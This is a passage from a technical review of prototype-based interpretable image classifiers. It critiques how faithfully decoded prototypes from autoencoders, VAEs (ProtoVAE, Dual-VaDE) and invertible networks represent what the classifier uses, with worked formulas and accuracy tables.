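García-Cuesta and colleagues concluded that the raw values of a prototype carry little meaning, and that its interpretability comes from the autoencoder and from how the prototypes are arranged in latent space. In the network with copied prototypes, those that looked like an 8 and a 9 were close together, while those that looked like a 2 and a 9 were farther apart. But freezing the prototypes fixes the distances between them before training starts, so if similar digits end up at neighboring points, the encoder must have learned to put them there.

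The random control weakens one common reason for trusting decoded prototypes, which is that they look good. A randomly chosen point can also decode to a sharp digit, so a sharp digit doesn't show that training found a representative point. The control doesn't show that the picture is unfaithful either. If the encoder places 3s around a random point, a 3 is the right picture for it, because the classifier uses the same encoder to compare images with that point. Faithfulness depends on whether the encoder maps the picture back close to the point, not on how the point was chosen. The control didn't measure this, which would have required encoding the sharp digits again.

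### The entropy score

García-Cuesta and colleagues also introduced a score for how clearly the final weights tie each prototype to one class, which they call normalized negative entropy. Let wₖⱼ be the weight of prototype j for class k, and let K be the number of classes. A negative weight means that closeness favors the class, so they reverse the signs and use the softmax function to turn each prototype's weights into shares that add up to 1:

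sₖⱼ = e^(−wₖⱼ) / Σₗ e^(−wₗⱼ)

They then compute the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread:

Hⱼ = −Σₖ sₖⱼ log sₖⱼ

The entropy Hⱼ is 0 if one class has the entire share, and log K if all K classes have equal shares. Each prototype scores 1 − Hⱼ / log K, and the network's score is the average over its prototypes. A score of 1 means every prototype belongs to a single class, and 0 means no prototype favors any class.

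The four-layer digit network scored 0.26, and the network with copied prototypes scored 0.18. García-Cuesta and colleagues took this as a sign that the weights were still coherent and specific to classes, even though the pictures had become hard to tell apart. A prototype would score 0.26 if one class had a share of about 54% and the other nine split the rest evenly. The weights that Li and colleagues published for their 15 digit prototypes score about 0.97, and even the prototype shared by 2, 7 and 8 scores 0.57.

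Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the score depends on the size of the weights. A classifier with one prototype per class and fixed weights of −1 and 0 always chooses the class of the nearest prototype, so its prototypes are about as specific as they can be. Yet it scores only 0.16 with two classes and 0.03 with ten. Shrinking its latent space tenfold and multiplying the weights by 100 would raise the score to almost exactly 1 without changing any predicted label. García-Cuesta and colleagues report a score of 1 for a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but this holds only if the entries are already shares rather than weights.

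The score also does not depend on the pictures. A prototype that looked like a clear 0 but belonged entirely to class 7 would get the highest possible score. García-Cuesta and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures overall sharpness and can miss individual contradictions, and their last experiment produced one they considered striking.

### A clear zero tied to "other"

In this experiment the networks only had to distinguish zeros from all other digits, with equal numbers of each. A four-layer network with four prototypes in its last layer reached 99.48% test accuracy. Two of the four prototypes decoded to shapeless clouds, and the entropy score was 0.14. García-Cuesta and colleagues interpreted this as a weak association between prototypes and classes, although the simple two-class classifier above would have an only slightly higher entropy score.

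They then copied the four prototypes into a network with one prototype layer, froze them and trained the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.83%. About a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images are zeros, so the balanced dataset had roughly 12,000 images and the test set about 1,200, which makes the improvement about four images. García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest that a well-structured set of prototypes helps a network learn, even if the prototypes look unclear. They introduced this experiment as one with frozen random prototypes, but they describe results for copied ones. Without the random control, there is little reason to attribute the improvement to the copied values, especially as random values had done about as well on all ten digits.

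In the new network, prototype 4 decodes to a clear 0, but its weights are split 66% for "other" and 34% for "zero". The 12 test images closest to it are all well-formed zeros, which the network labels correctly. García-Cuesta and colleagues describe such a prototype as a possible decoy, which looks like one class but drives predictions for another. They say the decisive signal for "other" is tied to a typical zero.

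The weights don't support this. Let dⱼ be the squared distance from an image to prototype j. The final layer has no constant term, so with two classes the logarithm of the odds is

log [P(other) / P(zero)] = Σⱼ (w_other,ⱼ − w_zero,ⱼ) dⱼ

Only the difference between a prototype's two weights matters. For prototype 4, the shares of 66% and 34% have a ratio of about 1.94. The logarithm of 1.94 is about 0.66, and because the shares come from the negated weights, the difference is −0.66. The prototype therefore contributes

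−0.66 · d₄

to the log odds of "other". A squared distance can't be negative, so this contribution is never in favor of "other". For an image at a squared distance of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of "other" by 0.94, which is almost no effect. At a squared distance of 3, it multiplies them by 0.14. Prototype 4 hardly affects the zeros that lie close to it, and it pushes distant images toward the label "zero". When the network correctly labels a 7 as "other", it does so despite prototype 4.

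The 66% means that if an image gets one unit closer to the prototype and its other distances stay the same, the odds of "other" rise by a factor of 1.94. The functional class of prototype 4 is therefore "other", which does differ from its visual class. But the odds rise only because a penalty on "other" gets smaller. García-Cuesta and colleagues seem to have read the weights as support that a class gains when an image resembles a prototype. That reading would suit a network like ProtoPNet, whose final layer takes similarities as input. The final layer of their network takes distances, so a prototype has the least influence on the images that resemble it most.

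One could defend the claim that looking like prototype 4 counts against being a zero by comparing each image with a typical one instead of with an image at distance zero. If the average squared distance to prototype 4 were 3, an image at distance zero would get about 2 fewer units of support for "zero" than a typical image. Even so, the 12 closest images all got the label "zero", so the other three prototypes must have favored "zero" for each of them.

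The published version of the paper adds that the weights tie only one of the four prototypes, prototype 2, to "zero", and that this one is correct. If the other three are all tied to "other", only prototype 2 can add to the log odds of "other", and it adds more the farther away an image is. The network can then label an image "other" only if the image is far enough from prototype 2, the one tied to "zero". (With all four prototypes tied to "other", it would label every image "zero".) This may not describe the right network, because the caption of the printed weight matrix refers to the four-layer network, while the text attributes the 66% to the copy.

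A direct test would be to set prototype 4's two weights equal, which removes it from the decision, and count how many labels change. Few might change, because the final layer need not rely much on a frozen prototype.

The picture seems accurate, since the prototype looks like a 0 and the test images that the encoder places closest to it are zeros. This is better evidence than Li and colleagues had for most of their prototypes, although encoding the picture itself would be a stronger test. Viewers are misled when they assume that a prototype's appearance shows how the weights use it. García-Cuesta and colleagues are right that users need more than the picture, and they propose training constraints or auditing tools to catch such contradictions. The July 2025 preprint of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* called the problem inherent to the architecture, but the version published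 in September calls it only potentially intrinsic. The later wording is better, because a designer can prevent this kind of mismatch by fixing the weights in advance.

### Prototypes made by averaging

AutoProtoNet has fixed weights of this kind. It is a few-shot classifier, which means that it learns to recognize new classes from a handful of labeled examples. It extends an earlier design called Prototypical Networks, in which the prototype of a class is simply the average of its encoded examples:

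pₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the examples of class k. The nearest prototype always determines the label. Each prototype belongs to the class whose examples produced it, and there are no learned weights that could tie it to a different one.

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson added a decoder to see what the averaged prototypes look like. They trained the network on many small tasks, each with 20 classes. For each class, the network computed a prototype from five images and then classified 15 others. The loss was the equally weighted sum of the classification loss and the reconstruction error on all of these images. The decoder therefore learned to reconstruct single images but was never trained to decode an average.

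AutoProtoNet was tested on two standard collections of photographs, miniImageNet (84 by 84 pixels) and CIFAR-FS (32 by 32 pixels). Each test task had five examples from each of five classes that were not in the training set, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. AutoProtoNet was compared with the same network without a decoder, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images from the much larger ImageNet collection, and an AutoProtoNet that started from that autoencoder's weights.

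| Model | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network, no decoder | 70.20% | 80.31% |
| AutoProtoNet | 70.61% | 80.16% |
| AutoProtoNet started from the autoencoder | 70.76% | 79.65% |
| Autoencoder trained only to reconstruct | 36.83% | 46.08% |

The confidence intervals extend about half a percentage point on either side, so the decoder made no clear difference to accuracy. The autoencoder was much less accurate, because a code can contain enough information to redraw an image without placing images of the same class near each other.

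Yet Sandoval-Segura and Lawson found AutoProtoNet's pictures of miniImageNet prototypes comparable in quality to the autoencoder's. A viewer could not have guessed from the pictures that one model classified images about twice as accurately as the other. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, since it was trained on ImageNet, which includes miniImageNet's test classes.

On CIFAR-FS, the prototype pictures were generally too blurry for people to judge whether the model had a good representation of a class. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson attributed the blur partly to the small, low-resolution images. Averaging could be another cause, as it may have been for the color of the car prototypes. The average encoding of five photographs taken from different sides need not match any possible photograph. In that case, a blur might be a fairly accurate picture of the prototype, and a decoder that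 produced a sharp object would be adding details that the prototype doesn't contain. Decoding the five examples one by one would help to tell these causes apart.

### Correcting a frying pan

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson also wanted people to be able to repair a prototype that looked wrong. They took 55 photographs of household objects with a phone, 11 each of door knobs, frying pans, light switches, oranges and water bottles. One photograph from each class served as its example, and the other ten were for testing. For the frying pan example, they deliberately chose a photograph of the back of the pan.

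With these prototypes, AutoProtoNet classified 80% of the test photographs correctly. It misclassified all ten photographs of frying pans and no others.

To correct the prototype, a person took one more photograph of a frying pan, this time the right way round. The encoder turned it into a point q, and the decoder drew a series of pictures along the straight line from the old prototype p to q:

g((1 − α)p + αq), with α between 0 and 1

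The person picked the picture that looked best, and the point it was drawn from became the new prototype. The network needed no further training. Accuracy rose to 98%, with a single mistake on a door knob. The network had labeled all the door knobs correctly before, and only the frying-pan prototype had moved, so this door knob must now have been closer to the frying-pan prototype than to the door-knob prototype.

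Moving that one prototype corrected the labels of all ten frying pans and caused one door knob to be misclassified, which shows that the prototype affects the classifier's predictions. Editing an explanation produced by a separate model after training would leave the classifier unchanged.

The improvement is much weaker evidence that the pictures are faithful. The new prototype was better because it used information from a second, more typical photograph, which would have helped even if the decoder had drawn only noise. The usual rule for two examples is to average their encodings, which sets α to 0.5. Another is to discard the bad example, which sets α to 1. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson don't report the accuracy of either, so it is unclear whether choosing α by eye worked better than a fixed rule.

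The person also did not need the decoder to notice the problem. With one example per class, the prototype is the encoding of that example, so the original photograph is a perfect picture of it, with a round-trip error of zero, and it shows the back of a pan. The decoder is useful only for points between the encodings of the two photographs, because no available photograph represents those points.

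The network also had an advantage because "frying pan" was one of its miniImageNet training classes. The encoder had already learned to group ordinary frying pans together, so it was likely to place a normal photograph near the ten test pans. Door knobs, light switches and water bottles were not among the training classes, so a correction to one of those might have been less successful.

A stronger experiment would start with prototypes whose faults the users didn't know about. Some users would see the correct decoded pictures while others saw pictures from the wrong points on the line, and the experimenters would compare the accuracy of the prototypes each group chose. If the users with the correct pictures chose better prototypes, that would show that the pictures contain usable information about where the prototypes lie. Encoding each picture again would show whether it lands near the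 point it was decoded from. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson acknowledged that their test set was small, and planned a study of whether the pictures help people understand the classifier's decisions.

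## ProtoVAE: prototypes in a variational autoencoder

The decoders of AutoProtoNet and the 2018 network learned to reconstruct images from the encodings of real images, but not from the points around those encodings, where prototypes usually lie. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also trains its decoder on those surrounding points. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) built a prototype classifier around a VAE and described its decoded prototypes as faithful explanations.

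### Encoding an image as a cloud

The encoder of a VAE maps an image to a normal distribution, whereas an ordinary encoder maps it to a single point. The VAE encoder outputs two lists of numbers, μ and σ, which give the distribution's mean and standard deviation in each coordinate. During training, the network draws a random point z from this distribution and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Each time the same image comes up, z is slightly different but the target is the same, so the decoder has to learn to draw roughly the same picture from any point the distribution is likely to produce.

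The random draws make reconstruction harder. If reconstruction were the only goal, the encoder would shrink every spread to almost zero and the network would become an ordinary autoencoder again. A VAE therefore adds a penalty for clouds that differ from a fixed distribution called the prior, which usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The loss for one image is

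‖x − g(z)‖² + KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. In this case it works out as

KL = ½ Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

where i runs over the coordinates. The μᵢ² pulls each cloud toward the origin, and the other terms are smallest when the spread is 1. If every cloud matched the prior exactly, all images would share one cloud and the decoder couldn't tell them apart. Reconstruction pushes the clouds apart and makes them narrower, the penalty does the reverse, and training settles on a compromise.

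### One prior for each prototype

A single prior at the origin suits a classifier poorly because it crowds all the classes into the same region. Gautam and colleagues gave each prototype its own prior, centered on the prototype with a standard deviation of 1. Only the priors of an image's own class apply to that image. For digits, the network has five prototypes per class and a 256-dimensional latent space.

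ProtoVAE takes its similarity function from ProtoPNet:

sim(z, p) = log [(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε is tiny, the similarity is about 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, 0.22 at 4 and 0.01 at 100. A linear layer with learned weights turns the similarities into class scores. This layer is not given the class of each prototype and has to learn it from the labels.

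The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_VAE + L_orth

L_pred is the cross-entropy loss. L_VAE combines the reconstruction error with the penalties for the new priors. For one image it is

‖x − g(z)‖² + Σⱼ wⱼ KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(pⱼ, 1))

where j runs over the prototypes of the image's class. The weight wⱼ is the image's similarity to prototype j, divided by the sum of its similarities to all the prototypes of that class. (The paper's supplement prints the KL term with a minus sign, which would reward images for moving away from their prototypes. The main text has it right.)

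Suppose there are two coordinates and the class has two prototypes, A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 2). The encoder gives an image the mean (1, 0) and a spread of 0.5 in both coordinates. In the formula for KL, the distance from the prototype takes the place of the distance from the origin, so the divergence from A's prior is

½ [(0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.39) + (0.25 + 0 − 1 + 1.39)] ≈ 1.14

The same calculation gives 2.64 for B. If the random draw lands on the mean, the similarities are 0.69 and 0.22, which makes the weights 0.76 and 0.24. The penalty is 0.76 × 1.14 + 0.24 × 2.64, or about 1.50. With an ε of 0.0001, moving the image's mean onto A would reduce the penalty to about 0.68.

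Blanchard and colleagues object to multiplying the similarity by the divergence, because the similarity is high exactly when the divergence is low, and they think this can have a contradictory effect. It doesn't in the example, since moving toward A lowers the divergence from A and also gives that low divergence more weight. Their own loss also multiplies each component's probability by a divergence.

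A more serious problem is that the weights hardly distinguish between prototypes that are far from the image. At squared distances of 20 and 22, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The penalty then pulls the image toward a point between the two prototypes, and pulls both prototypes toward the same images. If this happens for many images, all the prototypes of a class will drift toward its center.

L_orth is there to keep them apart:

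L_orth = Σₖ ‖Pₖᵀ Pₖ − I‖²

The columns of the matrix Pₖ are the prototypes of class k with their average subtracted, I is the identity matrix, and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The term pushes these columns toward right angles with each other and a length of 1. When Gautam and colleagues removed it, the digit prototypes of each class collapsed to the center of the class, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.2%.

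But L_orth doesn't push the prototypes far apart. At its minimum, any two prototypes of the same class are √2 (about 1.4) apart. A point drawn from a prior with a standard deviation of 1 in 256 coordinates typically lies about 16 (the square root of 256) from the center, so the priors of one class overlap almost completely. This may explain why ProtoVAE's prototypes are mostly orthogonal but occupy only a small region of the latent space, as *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) reports. Multiplying the weight of L_orth by 100 barely changed how varied the pictures were.

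Kjærsgaard and colleagues' PanVAE replaces L_orth with a term that rewards the prototypes of a class for spanning a large volume. It learned prototypes for three kinds of the digit 1: right-handed, left-handed and with a horizontal base. PanVAE can also push surplus prototypes away from all the data, so they suggest deleting any prototype that is not the most similar one for at least one training image. Blanchard and colleagues ran PanVAE without this deletion on photographs of house numbers, and some prototypes decoded to only noise.

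### Why the decoder should be more reliable at a prototype

In the 2018 network, R1 pulled each prototype toward a single training image. ProtoVAE's penalty draws all the images of a class, and the clouds around them, toward the class's prototypes, so the decoder should be trained on points on all sides of a prototype. Gautam and colleagues chose a VAE partly because prototypes can end up far from the training data, and they expected a VAE to produce better pictures there than a simple autoencoder.

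The random draws also discourage a steep decoder. If the picture changed sharply within a cloud, many sampled points would decode badly and the reconstruction error would rise. An ordinary autoencoder can shrink its latent space tenfold without increasing its reconstruction error by making the decoder ten times as steep. In a VAE, the spreads would have to shrink too, or neighboring clouds would merge. Reducing a spread from 1 to 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the penalty per coordinate, or about 460 over 256 coordinates.

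These are good reasons to expect an improvement, but they don't guarantee one. The pressure against steepness works on average, so the decoder could still be steep in places that the samples rarely reach. The prototype itself may be one such place, because hardly any points drawn from a 256-dimensional prior fall near its center. The decoder can learn to ignore coordinates that contain only noise, which makes the gap smaller than the distance of 16 suggests, but the decoder still has to interpolate. The priors also don't ensure that the encoder maps the decoded image back to the prototype, and Gautam and colleagues don't report the round-trip error.

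Without the KL penalty, the decoded prototypes for digits became unreliable and accuracy fell to 58.8%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points over four runs. Removing L_orth as well brought accuracy back up to 98.9%. The network can therefore classify digits without the KL penalty, and seems to need it mainly when L_orth restricts where the prototypes can go. As with the car prototypes that Li and colleagues trained without R1, the bad pictures may have accurately shown prototypes that were far from any real image.

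### Accuracy, and two very different scores for ProtoPNet

Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with ProtoPNet and with a conventional network that had ProtoVAE's encoder followed by a linear layer. The datasets included ten classes of doodles from QuickDraw and the house numbers of SVHN. The same group compared ProtoVAE and ProtoPNet again a year later (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023). *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* mainly introduced KMEx, a way to add prototypes to a trained classifier, and used both models as baselines.

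| Dataset | Conventional, 2022 | ProtoVAE, 2022 | ProtoPNet, 2022 | ProtoVAE, 2023 | ProtoPNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 91.9% | 85.4% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 84.6% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| QuickDraw | 86.7% | 87.5% | 58.7% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| SVHN | 92.3% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |

Making the prototypes decodable did not noticeably reduce accuracy. In the 2022 results, ProtoVAE was at least as accurate as the conventional network on every dataset except SVHN, where it was 0.1 points behind. It led by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and this lead is probably real for this encoder because each figure had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

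ProtoVAE's large lead over ProtoPNet did not last. In the 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10, ProtoPNet had to use ProtoVAE's small encoder, which has four convolutional layers. In 2023, ProtoPNet used ResNet-34, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers averaged the grid of vectors so that each prototype represented a whole image instead of a patch. ProtoVAE kept its small encoder on CIFAR-10 because it had failed to converge on some datasets with a larger one. In the 2022 paper, a pretrained ResNet-18 had lowered ProtoVAE's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 80.5%.

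Encoder size can't fully explain ProtoPNet's 17-point gain. In the conventional network, the small encoder reached 83.9% and ResNet-34 reached 85.6%, a difference of less than 2 points. The rest of the gain presumably comes from pretraining, whole-image prototypes or other training settings, but all of these changed together in the 2023 paper. In 2022, Gautam and colleagues had blamed projection, arguing that too few training images represent their class well. ProtoPNet still projected its prototypes in 2023, so projection alone doesn't cause such a loss.

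Results from Kjærsgaard and colleagues also suggest that the 2022 baseline was unusually weak. They got 98.8% from ProtoPNet on MNIST and 89.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Blanchard and colleagues, however, copied the older figures, including the 67.8%, into their comparison. The accuracy results give no good reason to prefer decoded prototypes to projected ones.

### Tests of heatmaps

Gautam and colleagues call a model transparent if it performs its task using learned concepts instead of a complex black box, and if those concepts can be shown as images. For them, a trustworthy model must match the accuracy of its closest conventional counterpart, give similar explanations for similar images, and show the real contribution of the input's features to the prediction. Neither definition requires the picture of a prototype to represent it faithfully. A decoder that produced one stock picture per class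 would meet the requirement for visible concepts, and the requirements for trustworthiness concern the input image.

Their quantitative tests follow the definitions. For each image and prototype, they made a heatmap of the pixels responsible for the similarity, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the similarity backward through the encoder and divides it among the pixels. They then masked the least relevant half of the pixels. The average drop is the percentage by which the similarity falls, counting increases as zero, and the average increase is the share of cases in which it rises. If the heatmap marks the right pixels, the average drop should be low and the average increase high.

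| Dataset | Average drop, ProtoPNet | Average drop, ProtoVAE | Average increase, ProtoPNet | Average increase, ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| QuickDraw | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

ProtoVAE did better overall, but not on SVHN. A small drop is ambiguous, because a similarity that hardly responded to the image would also produce one.

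A third test, relevance ordering, measured how quickly the predicted probability of a test image's class rose as the image's most relevant pixels were gradually added to a random image. ProtoVAE beat ProtoPNet on MNIST, QuickDraw and SVHN. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's heatmaps did worse than a random pixel order.

Two of these results reversed in the 2023 paper, where Gautam and colleagues started from the complete image, replaced the least relevant pixels with noise, and scored each model by the area under the resulting curve. ProtoPNet scored 0.572 on MNIST against 0.200 for ProtoVAE, and 0.667 against 0.129 on QuickDraw. This time ProtoVAE's MNIST heatmaps did worse than a random order. ProtoVAE was still ahead on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, with 0.832 against 0.698. The ranking evidently depends on the encoder and details of the test.

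Whichever ranking is right, it does not evaluate the decoded prototypes. The heatmaps come from the encoder, the similarity function and, for relevance ordering, the class weights, so deleting the decoder after training would not change any of these scores.

### What evidence there is for the pictures

The best evidence in the 2022 paper is a comparison of four decoded prototypes with the three training images closest to each in latent space. A 4 with an extended bar has similar 4s as neighbors, a banana facing left has other bananas facing left, and a white dog on a dark background has other white dogs. The fourth prototype is a sandal. The neighbors depend on the encoder and not on the decoder, so the match suggests that the decoded pictures contain some accurate information about where the prototypes lie. But four examples are very few, and the comparison doesn't show where the encoder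 would place the decoded pictures themselves.

On CelebA, the network had to distinguish men from women, with 20 prototypes for each, and reached 98.2% accuracy. The picture of one male prototype looked anomalous, so Gautam and colleagues examined the latent space and found the prototype among the encodings of women. They suggest that it helps with long-haired men, whom the other male prototypes don't represent. The odd picture seems to have correctly reflected the prototype's unusual location, which a renderer that always produced a typical man would have hidden. Gautam and colleagues don't report the prototype's class weights, so its functional class is unknown.

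They also decoded points along the line between two prototypes, for example from a 2 to a 7, and took the smooth series of pictures as a sign that the latent space is fully transparent. The series is evidence that the decoder's output changes gradually, which matters for continuity. But the encoder could still map the intermediate pictures to points away from that line.

Blanchard and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained ProtoVAE to separate odd from even digits, with unequal numbers of each digit and 20 prototypes in total. Most of the prototypes decoded to abstract shapes. Nearly all the test images were closest to one of a few prototypes, so the others probably lay in regions without data. Two prototypes that looked close together on a map of the latent space decoded to very different images. This may mean that the decoder is steep, but such maps reduce hundreds of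 dimensions to two and can distort distances.

Unused prototypes also appeared in the 2023 paper. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every ProtoVAE prototype was the most similar one for at least one training image, but 56% of the prototypes on QuickDraw and 34% on CelebA were not the most similar for any. Such prototypes can still affect the scores through the linear layer, but "this looks like that" is a misleading description of what they do.

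Blanchard and colleagues also measured the mean squared pixel difference between each image and the picture of its closest prototype. For ProtoVAE it was 0.0086 on MNIST and 0.0076 on Fashion-MNIST, against 0.0041 and 0.0023 for their own model. They interpret this as a disconnection between ProtoVAE's latent space and what the images look like. Pictures score better on this measure when they resemble the inputs, but a faithful picture need not resemble them if the classifier ignores much of what is visible. Blur also improves the score, because the average of a group of images has the smallest mean squared difference from its members. ProtoVAE's pictures were blurry but still scored worse, probably because they were too similar to each other to cover the variety in the data.

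### Does blur show a "real mean"?

ProtoVAE's prototype images are often blurry, especially on CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues consider this an advantage because, they argue, each prototype represents the "real mean" of a subset of its class. They argue that methods that display the nearest training image produce sharper pictures only because they show one particular example.

Squared error would produce blur even if the mean had no special role in the classification. Suppose two images have two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where 1 is white and 0 is black. Suppose also that their clouds overlap, and that a sampled point z is equally likely to have come from either. The decoder can produce only one image at z. If it produces (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. If it produces (0.5, 0.5), the error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Two gray pixels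 give the lowest possible average error, although no image in the data contains a gray pixel.

In general, the picture with the smallest expected error at z is

g(z) = Σᵢ rᵢ(z) xᵢ

where rᵢ(z) is the probability that a sample at z came from image i. How blurry this is depends on how much the clouds overlap. Put the two images at −1 and +1 on a line, each with a spread of 1. Even at +1, the exact center of the second image's cloud, the best picture is (0.12, 0.88). With a spread of 0.5 it is almost exactly (0, 1).

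Experiments in the 2022 supplement fit this account. When Gautam and colleagues raised the weight of the reconstruction loss from 0.1 to 100 on QuickDraw, the pictures became sharper and whiskers became visible on the cats. A higher weight penalizes overlapping clouds more heavily. Using 20 prototypes per class instead of 3 also helped. With 3, the CIFAR-10 automobile prototypes were hard to recognize as cars. Blur therefore depends on training choices as well as on the class. Each setting also produces a different encoder and different prototypes, so the sharper and blurrier pictures show different points.

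A blurred picture can still be informative, because its sharp areas are where the images that share a region of latent space agree, and its blurred areas are where they differ. Gautam and colleagues go further in discussing CelebA, describing crisp features, such as skin and hair color, as more important than blurred ones, such as the background. But a feature can vary a great deal among these images and still determine the label.

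The two-pixel images show how badly this can go wrong. One class could consist of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another of (0, 0) and (1, 1). A classifier could separate them perfectly by checking whether the two pixels match. If each class has one prototype, and both images of a class are equally likely at its prototype, the best picture for both prototypes is (0.5, 0.5). The encoder can't map this one picture back to both prototypes, which lie at different points. Although the picture is the mean of each class, it doesn't show the feature that the classifier uses to separate them.

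SVHN may be a milder example. Its photographs often contain parts of neighboring house numbers, but ProtoVAE's prototypes show a single digit. Gautam and colleagues consider this more faithful to the class than ProtoPNet's training images, which include the neighbors. But averaging would remove the neighbors even if the classifier used them, because they differ from one photograph to the next while the labeled digit stays in the middle. One could test whether the classifier ignores the neighbors by erasing them from a photograph and checking whether its similarities to the prototypes change.

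"Mean" could also refer to the latent space, where a prototype may lie near the average of a group of encodings. The decoded prototype doesn't have to match the pixel average of that group. To test the claim, one could average the training images nearest to a prototype, compare that average with the decoded picture, and encode both. If both encodings were near the prototype, the blur would be a faithful part of the picture. An encoder trained on sharp photographs might well map them elsewhere.

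Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder limits the quality of their explanations, and suggest trying more powerful generative models next, including normalizing flows.

### Dual-VaDE: sharper prototypes without labels

Later work has also tried to make the prototypes of a VAE sharper. *Dual-VaDE* (Zheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to brain scans, without labels. It starts from VaDE, an earlier VAE whose prior is a mixture of normal distributions. Training fits these distributions to the data, and decoding the mean of each one gives a prototype.

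Zheng and colleagues think that such prototypes are often blurred because one code has to describe both the overall anatomy and fine texture. Their model has two encoders, one for the scan and one for its Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase. The phase determines where the waves line up to form edges, so discarding it would lose the boundaries between tissues. The second encoder keeps the phase by taking the real and imaginary parts of the transform as two input channels.

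Write z_s for the spatial code and z_f for the Fourier code. For each prototype k, the prior treats the two codes together as one normal distribution with the covariance matrix

| | z_s | z_f |
|---|---|---|
| **z_s** | Sₖˢ | Cₖ |
| **z_f** | Cₖᵀ | Sₖᶠ |

The blocks on the diagonal describe how each code varies among the scans that belong to the prototype, and Cₖ describes how the two codes vary together. A learned linear map then combines them into a single code for the decoder:

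z* = βW_s z_s + αW_f z_f

Between ordinary training steps, the model calculates the probability that each scan belongs to each prototype and uses these probabilities as weights to update the means and covariances. The linear map takes the mean for prototype k to a point, which the decoder turns into the prototype's picture.

Zheng and colleagues used 253 brain scans of Alzheimer's patients aged 63 to 75, 202 for training and 51 for testing. They trained models with three, five and seven prototypes and measured how well the test scans separated into groups. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if scans are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The Davies–Bouldin score divides the scatter within groups by the distance between them, so lower is better. The figures are averages over three training runs.

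| Prototypes | Silhouette, VaDE | Silhouette, Dual-VaDE | Davies–Bouldin, VaDE | Davies–Bouldin, Dual-VaDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.648 | 0.841 | 0.451 |
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.610 | 1.179 | 0.449 |
| 7 | 0.393 | 0.447 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

Including the phase in the Fourier encoder's input seems to matter. Adding the spatial encoder raised the silhouette score every time when the phase was included, but lowered it for three and five prototypes when the Fourier encoder received only the strengths of the waves.

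These scores describe how encodings are arranged in latent space, and an encoder could produce tight, well-separated groups whose decoded pictures were poor. They also aren't calculated directly from the learned prototypes, because Zheng and colleagues fitted a new mixture to the encodings after training and used it to assign the test scans. The evidence for sharper pictures is a figure in which the prototypes do look sharp, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure sharpness. Dual-VaDE still trains its decoder on squared error, so its prototypes are subject to averaging. They may be sharper because the scans in each group are more alike, or because their clouds overlap less.

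Without class labels, a prototype has no functional class, so it is less clear what its picture should be faithful to. One candidate is the model's own grouping of the scans. Dual-VaDE compares each scan with the mixture and calculates its probability of belonging to each prototype, which is much like classifying scans into groups the model has defined itself. A faithful picture would show the mean used in that comparison. The round-trip check still applies, with two encoders instead of one, and one could also check whether the model assigns the picture to the same prototype. Zheng and colleagues do not report the result of either check.

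Zheng and colleagues conclude that Dual-VaDE uncovers distinct neuroanatomical subtypes, which is a claim about patients' brains as well as the model. A picture could pass the round-trip check perfectly and still represent a group that exists only because the researchers asked for five groups instead of three. The claim would be better supported if the same groups appeared in scans from another hospital, or if the groups differed in something the model never received, such as how quickly the patients' memory declined. The 51 test scans are too few to settle the question, since with seven prototypes the average group contains about seven patients.

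## ProtINN and ProtoFlow: prototypes in an invertible network

Gautam and colleagues named normalizing flows as a possible replacement for ProtoVAE's decoder. A normalizing flow is a network in which every step has an exact inverse. Running it backward from a prototype produces the prototype's image, so there is no separate decoder to train. *Extending explainability of generative classifiers with prototypical parts* (Peters, 2022) builds ProtINN on an invertible network, and *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) builds ProtoFlow on a different one.

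### A network that runs backward

Many flows for images get their inverse from coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ to the output and also feeds it to a small ordinary network, which returns a scale s and a shift t. The layer then uses s and t to change the other half:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = s·x₂ + t

Going backward, y₁ is an exact copy of x₁, so the small network returns the same s and t as before, and

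x₂ = (y₂ − t) / s

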